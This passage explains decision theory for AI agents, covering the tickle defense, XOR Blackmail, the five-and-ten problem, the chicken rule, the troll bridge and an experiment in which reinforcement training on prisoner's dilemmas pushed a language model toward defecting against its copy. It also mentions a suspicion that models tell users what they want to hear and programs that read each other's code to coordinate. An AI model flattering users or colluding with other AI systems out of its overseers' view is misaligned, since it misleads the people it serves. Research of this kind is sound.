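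An AI agent that cannot introspect well might learn its policy by experiment, since a program could easily run itself a thousand times. But reading the results puts the agent in a new situation, where its policy may be different, and ratifiability requires it to know what it will do *after* reading them. The predictor's copy would also have to be in that new situation, or the two might no longer share a policy.

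### Is taking both boxes a cost?

Eells and Huttegger would both count this result in the defense's favor. Many people who prefer EDT disagree, because taking one box is a large part of EDT's appeal. A commenter on *Does Evidential Decision Theory Really Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the tickle defense resolves several difficulties for EDT but "unfortunately" seems to turn it into something very like CDT.

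Demski also saw this as a drawback. He thought EDT and CDT agents with enough self-knowledge would come to reason the same way about actions they don't take, and would do badly in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma as a result. He suggested solving those problems by other means, such as updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A UDT agent compares whole policies, so it cooperates with its copy, since always cooperating scores 1 and always defecting scores 0.

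The predictor will respond to a designer's choice of which program to deploy, so a program that takes one box will end up with more money than one that takes both. This does not refute CDT as advice to an agent whose boxes are already filled, but few designers would want to build an agent that predictably ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

### Predictors that foresee the random draw

Computers usually get their random numbers from a fixed calculation that begins with a number called a seed. A predictor with both the code and the seed could work out the agent's exact action, not just its probability. The theorem's third assumption then fails, because the seed, as well as the policy, connects the action with the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that knows its policy would again be certain of getting the million if it took one box, so it would take one box, while a CDT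 agent would still take both.

Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the policy is more realistic for AI. They argue that someone with an agent's source code can predict how often it will take each action, but the agent can still choose each action at least pseudo-randomly. This is plausible as long as the predictor doesn't know the random seed.

For the other cases, Demski proposed a "law of logical causality". Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning that the event had occurred would change the probability the agent gives to that action. A perfect predictor's prediction meets this condition, so a CDT agent following the law would also take one box. The smoking lesion does not meet it if the agent knows its policy, because learning about the lesion would not change the probability the agent gives to smoking.

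The law restores agreement by changing what counts as a cause, sometimes in strange ways. Suppose a lesion makes people's hands slip towards a cigarette after they have decided not to smoke. Learning that they have the lesion makes smoking more likely, so under the law the lesion counts as an effect of smoking, even though they were born with it.

An EDT agent can also handle such slips by treating its conclusion, rather than its final act, as what it chooses. Suppose the agent sometimes ignores its conclusion and acts on impulse. Its impulses may correlate with other things, but if they occur equally often whichever conclusion it reaches, they are not evidence for or against either one. This approach deals with the slips without calling the lesion an effect. It does not by itself make the agent defect against its copy, since the two copies' conclusions may still be correlated.

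Demski became less confident in the theorem's significance because of XOR Blackmail. In this puzzle, a perfect predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay after getting the letter, but not both. Among homeowners who get the letter, those who pay have no termites and those who refuse do. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Paying doesn't remove termites, but an agent that experimented with paying and refusing would find the same pattern every time. In a note added to *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski wrote that there seems to be a real notion of causality here that such an agent could not learn from its experiments, and that he didn't know where it came from.

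### Actions with probability zero

In 2017 Demski asked whether advanced AIs might face a fundamental barrier to introspection that would stop EDT and CDT from agreeing. He thought they would not, because mathematicians had shown that some formal systems could have largely accurate beliefs about their own beliefs. But he later doubted whether EDT and CDT would still agree once an agent knew itself well enough to rule out some of its actions entirely.

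In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two glass boxes. The small one contains $100. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent seeing $1,000 in the large box. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent finds $1,000 in it. Otherwise, the real agent finds it empty.

Suppose the agent sees the $1,000 and is sure that it is not in a simulation. It can infer that it will take only the large box, so taking both has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined under EDT. Exploration does not help, because if the agent were going to explore by taking both boxes, the predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty.

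Experience does not help either. A real agent never sees a full box and then takes both, so it never learns what would happen if it did. Demski found that a learning agent could start with almost any belief about what would happen, and that this belief would determine its choice. An agent that expected disaster from taking both would take only one box, and so would never see evidence that corrected its belief.

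The natural solution is for the agent to consider that it might be the simulation. It then can no longer infer from a full box what it will do. If it is in the simulation, taking both boxes would leave the real agent with $100 instead of $1,000, so it takes only the large box. But this solution requires the agent to doubt what it sees, and Demski's theorem assumes that agents trust their observations. He concluded that if an agent may doubt its observations here, it may do so in other problems too, including many where every action has some chance of occurring.

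Demski had previously treated updateless reasoning and reasoning about actions not taken as separate problems, but he now doubted that they could be separated. Earlier work by Jessica Taylor and Caspar Oesterheld suggested that both CDT and EDT could imitate UDT if the agent reasoned in the right way about which of several indistinguishable situations it was in.

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, pointed out that the EDT version imitates it better than the CDT version does. In his example, a driver on a road with two identical exits can't tell which one he is at. Taking the first exit is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If his policy is always to exit, then under the CDT version he reasons that he must be at the first exit, and that if he drove on he would take the second and get 0. He therefore exits and gets 1. Under the EDT version, he evaluates each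 policy as a whole, so he drives past both exits and gets 2.

The driver makes a mistake similar to that of an agent that defects against its copy. Each holds its policy fixed and finds that changing a single act would make the outcome worse, although changing the whole policy would make it better. Demski accepted the correction and no longer endorses the direction he proposed in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

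### Training without self-knowledge

Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, can produce ratifiable behavior in an agent that knows nothing about its policy. Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one and 10p + 5 when it takes both. It can settle only on taking both, which earns 5, although always taking one would earn 10.

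Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, cannot adopt that policy.

The Kimi experiment, from August 2026, tested whether such training would also change a language model's opinions about decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In one, two market vendors each decided whether to cut prices. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "defect". Some raised the reward for defecting alone from 2 to 10.

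At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 90% of responses cooperate, a cooperating response scores about 0.8 and a defecting one about 1.8, while the group's average is 0.9. Training therefore favors defection, even though the average score falls as defection spreads. After 70 steps, the model's behavior had settled.

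In the vendor example, the model at first reasoned that its copy would match its choice, so it kept its price. By the end, it reasoned that cutting the price was better whatever the copy did.

The change extended to abstract questions. When the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. They also gave it 130 questions from a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory. Its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 of these, and changed the other way on 2.

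The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. One commenter doubted that a model has a stable preference among decision theories, and suspected that it tells users what they seem to want to hear. That may well be true of a single answer, but it doesn't explain why the answers changed after training.

Commenters also disagreed about whether training algorithms follow EDT or CDT. One accepted that the type of algorithm used on Kimi leads to CDT, but thought that PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, leads to EDT. When a critic argued that PPO would also reinforce defection, the commenter answered that in the critic's example, the part of the system that assigns rewards had access to the probability of cooperating, so the tickle defense applied. The critic thought that PPO was following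 CDT, but allowed that the disagreement might be about words. Either description also fits Kimi's training. All 16 responses come from the same policy, so whether one cooperates is no evidence of how often the others do.

A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised a case that helps to distinguish the two views. Suppose developers fixed the random numbers so that the two copies always did the same thing. Cooperating responses would then score 1 and defecting ones 0, so training would reinforce cooperation, even though neither copy's action affects the other's. This favors the tickle-defense reading, because the algorithm reinforces whatever is correlated with a high score, and it agrees with CDT only when the policy screens off the action.

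The algorithm has this defense, but the model does not. Kimi never learned how often it cooperated, and its reasoning after training did not mention its policy. It had adopted the causal argument for defecting without the self-knowledge that, in Eells's account, makes EDT agree with CDT. The same commenter on the Redwood Research blog thought a model that knew how it had been trained might not generalize this way, because it could conclude that its actions would give it evidence about its surroundings in deployment but not during training.

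## Agents that have their code but cannot derive their action

A program that can read its own code might know its action as well as its policy. If it uses no random numbers, its code and input determine what it will do, and standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an ideal agent of this kind already knows its action. EDT then cannot assign a value to any other action, because conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing by zero.

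The agent needs a logical counterfactual, an answer to what would happen if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier because they concern possible situations, such as rain yesterday. Asking what would follow if a program that outputs A had output B is more like asking what would follow if 17 were even.

CDT avoids the division by zero because its formula does not condition on the act. But it needs a causal diagram that represents the act as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate description of a machine contains no such node, only a large number of transistors.

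### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant give it a simple program that spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent finds such a proof, although none ought to exist, and takes the $5.

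The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable in the system, it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
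2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own logic can establish all this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps is a mistake in logic, and giving the agent more time to think doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. They admit that they rigged the program slightly, since it takes the $5 only if it finds a proof. A fairer program would take whichever action its first proof favored, and here it would find the short, non-spurious proof first and take the $10. But spurious proofs are short too, and they hardly lengthen as the world gets more complicated, so in a world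 that is hard to predict, the program may find the spurious proof first.

Demski and Garrabrant answer the objection that no real machine can be certain of its action because its hardware might fail. They reply that an agent 95% sure that it faces this problem can go wrong in the same way within that 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that a little uncertainty can also produce absurd expectations. Their agent chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, it treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, and so values that option at −$900. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms its belief. An agent that initially expected to take the $100 would take it, for an equally bad reason.

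### The chicken rule and its price

One remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), the agent will never find such a proof, because acting on the proof would make its conclusion false. The rule blocks the five-and-ten argument at step 1, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. The chicken rule might apply instead, and the agent cannot prove that it won't.

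Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that gets the same protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it proved that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action led to the best outcome, since anything follows from a contradiction, and it would then take that action.

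This protection works only when the agent is evaluating itself. The same method can fail when someone uses it to find the best choice for a program that always outputs "Low". If "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1, the method may pick "Med", because it can prove that the program never outputs "Med" and therefore that "Med" would be worth 3. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent.

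The drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent can no longer predict its own action. Eells wanted an agent to learn from its deliberation until its act would give it no new information. A consistent agent that follows the chicken rule can never finish that process.

Random exploration has a similar drawback. Demski and Garrabrant say that it works only if the agent cannot foresee when it will explore, and that even then the agent can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose an agent applying to be a security guard sometimes steals at random, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy, so the agent could wrongly learn from its random thefts that a policy of stealing would not keep it from being hired.

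The post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious proofs can arise in another way. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan proves that it will picture only a 5. Choosing 10 would mean picturing a 10, which is a contradiction, so the agent can prove anything about choosing 10. This seems to work only against an agent that fails to combine the two facts, because together they prove that the agent will not choose 10, which would trigger the rule.

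### Fallenstein's trading agent

Fallenstein's stock-trading agent knows its goals and can have its own code, yet it still chooses badly if it follows EDT. As Soares and Fallenstein describe the case, the agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million, so its expected loss is $600,000. A researcher who has the agent's code and predicts it perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the agent for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure without revealing which case holds.

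Once the message arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing implies that there is one and it loses $150 million, so EDT pays. The scandal's initial probability, here 0.4%, doesn't affect this calculation, so EDT would pay any fee below $150 million.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
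| Agent that refuses when asked | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

CDT refuses to pay, because paying cannot affect whether there is a scandal. Paying only changes the circumstances in which the researcher writes, and it costs the agent $99.6 million on average. An EDT agent that foresaw the scheme would in a way agree with CDT, since it would block the researcher's messages in advance.

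XOR Blackmail, the later version with a homeowner and termites, has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fee at $1,000 and the termite damage at $1,000,000. XOR Blackmail is a stronger case against EDT than Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

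The trading agent pays only if a scandal is at least 67 percentage points more likely given that it refuses than given that it pays. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, an agent that refuses gets most of its messages through mistaken predictions. For such an agent, the chance of a scandal given a message is only 28%, so EDT refuses. It pays only if the researcher's accuracy exceeds about 99.8%. The homeowner is easier to exploit, because the fee is worth paying if the chance of termites differs by a tenth of a percentage point, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

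### Translating the tickle defense

Demski tried to apply Eells's argument to the trading agent. Suppose that paying is the right choice under EDT. The agent can work this out, so it knows that the researcher predicted payment, and this knowledge should screen off its action from the prediction. When it considers refusing, it should still believe that the researcher expected it to pay, and the chance of a scandal should stay the same. Refusing would then save $100 million, so the agent would refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

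Demski found this implausible. To suppose that it refuses, the agent has to suppose that its reasoning came out differently. The natural way to do that is to imagine a world in which the argument for paying fails and the researcher knew it would. In that world, the message means there is a scandal.

He then specified that the agent has its source code, assigns probabilities to logical statements it hasn't settled, and follows the chicken rule. The agent cannot predict that it will pay, because it doesn't know whether the chicken rule will make it do something else. But it knows that the researcher predicted correctly, so refusing is still evidence of a scandal, and the agent pays. He concluded that the tickle defense "fails as a result of the chicken rule".

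The rule could never take effect in a consistent agent, but the agent can't prove that it is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives this limit, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. The agent therefore has to allow that the rule might take effect.

The chicken rule is probably only part of the explanation. Without it, an agent certain that it would pay could not evaluate refusing, because it would have to condition on something it considers impossible. If the agent has even a small doubt that it will pay, refusing has a value under EDT, but a perfect predictor would have foreseen the refusal, so the agent's choice is again fully correlated with the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore hold that the tickle defense does not help here and that an EDT agent pays "even if she has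 perfect self-knowledge". The only way they see to stop it from paying is to make it certain that it will refuse.

An agent that knows its policy but not its random bits does better, provided the researcher can't see the bits either. Suppose it pays with probability q, and the researcher makes the prediction by running a copy with fresh random bits. After a message, the chance of a scandal is

0.004(1 − q) / (0.004(1 − q) + 0.996q)

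whichever action the agent's own bits select. Paying is then no evidence about the scandal, so EDT refuses except when exploring, as Demski's theorem about agents that know their policies implies. If the researcher can foresee the bits, knowing q no longer protects the agent.

### The troll bridge

An agent can't establish by reading its code whether its logic is consistent. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the problem with Demski, showed that this fact about the agent's logic can play the same role as the lesion. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits him with the results, presents the argument as a story in which an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

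In the version with probabilities, the agent combines EDT with a form of the chicken rule: if it assigns an action probability zero, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they tie. It is certain of anything it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, this never happens, so crossing is safe. But the agent can reason as follows.

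1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I can't have done so for the expected utility, since I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. The chicken rule must have made me cross.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent stays off the bridge because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, although no explosion would have happened. Since it is certain and not weighing a risk, it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

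*Troll Bridge* compares this with the smoking lesion problem. A hidden flaw, inconsistent logic, would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Crossing is evidence of the flaw, but the agent can't remove the flaw by staying off the bridge. Eisenstat argued that consistency might therefore count as a cause of the agent's choice, so CDT would hold consistency fixed. A CDT agent that assigned a 1% probability to inconsistency would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and would cross.

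So EDT and CDT can disagree about what an agent should do even if it has read every line of its own code. For the tickle defense to work, the agent would need some inner sign of whether the logic was sound. It might find a contradiction, but if the system is consistent, it can never prove from within that there isn't one. However, it is odd to call the consistency of arithmetic a cause of anything, and Demski was unsure whether agents should in general treat it as one.

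One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is safe must have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. The post's author granted that this might excuse an agent that acts only on proofs, but thought an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to cross as a calculated risk.

Another commenter objected that a real agent can search only finitely many proofs, and that Löb's theorem does not apply to such an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following earlier work by Andrew Critch, gives a version of the theorem for limited searches. Roughly, if a system can verify that finding a proof of a statement within the search limit would make that statement true, then such a proof exists once the limit is large enough. Limiting the search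 is therefore not enough to escape the trap, though someone would still have to rework the bridge argument to include the limits.

Experience may not help either. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that learns the probabilities of logical statements over time could cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't reason about proofs, so it can keep crossing if it starts out expecting to do well. Dropping the chicken rule would not fix agents that do reason about proofs, because it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

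### Three ways to suppose a different action

An early proposal was that an agent should trust a hypothetical if its proof was much shorter than any proof of the opposite. Eisenstat originally devised the mathematics of the troll bridge to refute that idea. Three other approaches have lasted longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) applies CDT's method to logical dependence. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It supposes a different output, changes whatever depends on that output, including its copies' actions and predictions of its own, and holds everything else fixed. In the trading case, the researcher's message depends on the output but the scandal doesn't, so the agent refuses. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output, so the agent takes one box. An FDT agent that held the consistency of its logic fixed would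 presumably cross the bridge.

FDT needs a diagram of which facts depend on which computations, and Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to draw one in general. The diagram would have to show that two programs in different languages compute the same function, and represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Demski's law of logical causality is one attempt at a rule for drawing such diagrams, but it has the strange results already described.

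An updateless agent refuses to pay in the trading case, and it doesn't need such a diagram to reach that choice. It compares policies before any message arrives, when paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million and refusing has an expected loss of $0.6 million. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when updateless agents would want to rewrite themselves. They find that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no reason to do so if the world rewards agents only for how they behave. For an agent that chooses a single action at a time, the result also requires assuming that it never fails to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues call these results mathematical sketches.

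Their agents evaluate an action by conditioning on "I do a", which makes sense only if the agent doesn't already know the details of its policy. Updateless choice therefore depends on limited self-knowledge, unlike Eells's defense, which requires a lot of it. Updateless choice is also harder to apply at the troll bridge, because the agent there would have to set aside a theorem it has proved, whereas the trading agent can set aside a message it has received. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant listed this problem, which they call logical updatelessness, as open.

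The third approach lets the code depend on the policy. An agent that considers another action supposes that it had different code all along, and that anyone who read its code read the different version. This is possible because a different program could take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people outside a decision problem solve it in much the same way, by imagining a different agent in the same place. This is harder for the agent inside the problem, because it cannot observe how the world would respond to a different program. It also has to decide which different program to imagine. In the cosmic ray problem, both a sensible program and a damaged one would take the $100, and the agent's answer depends on which one it imagines.

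In 2021 Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. MIRI, the research institute where he worked, reported this in a newsletter, along with Alex Mennen's critique of one of his core arguments.

Work from 2026 makes better use of Löb's theorem. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they are not copies. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a program cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate if their search limits are large enough. Neither has to work out what would happen if it acted differently, because its rule requires only a proof about its opponent. The designer had to compare this rule with others, but it is easy to imagine a different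 program from the outside.
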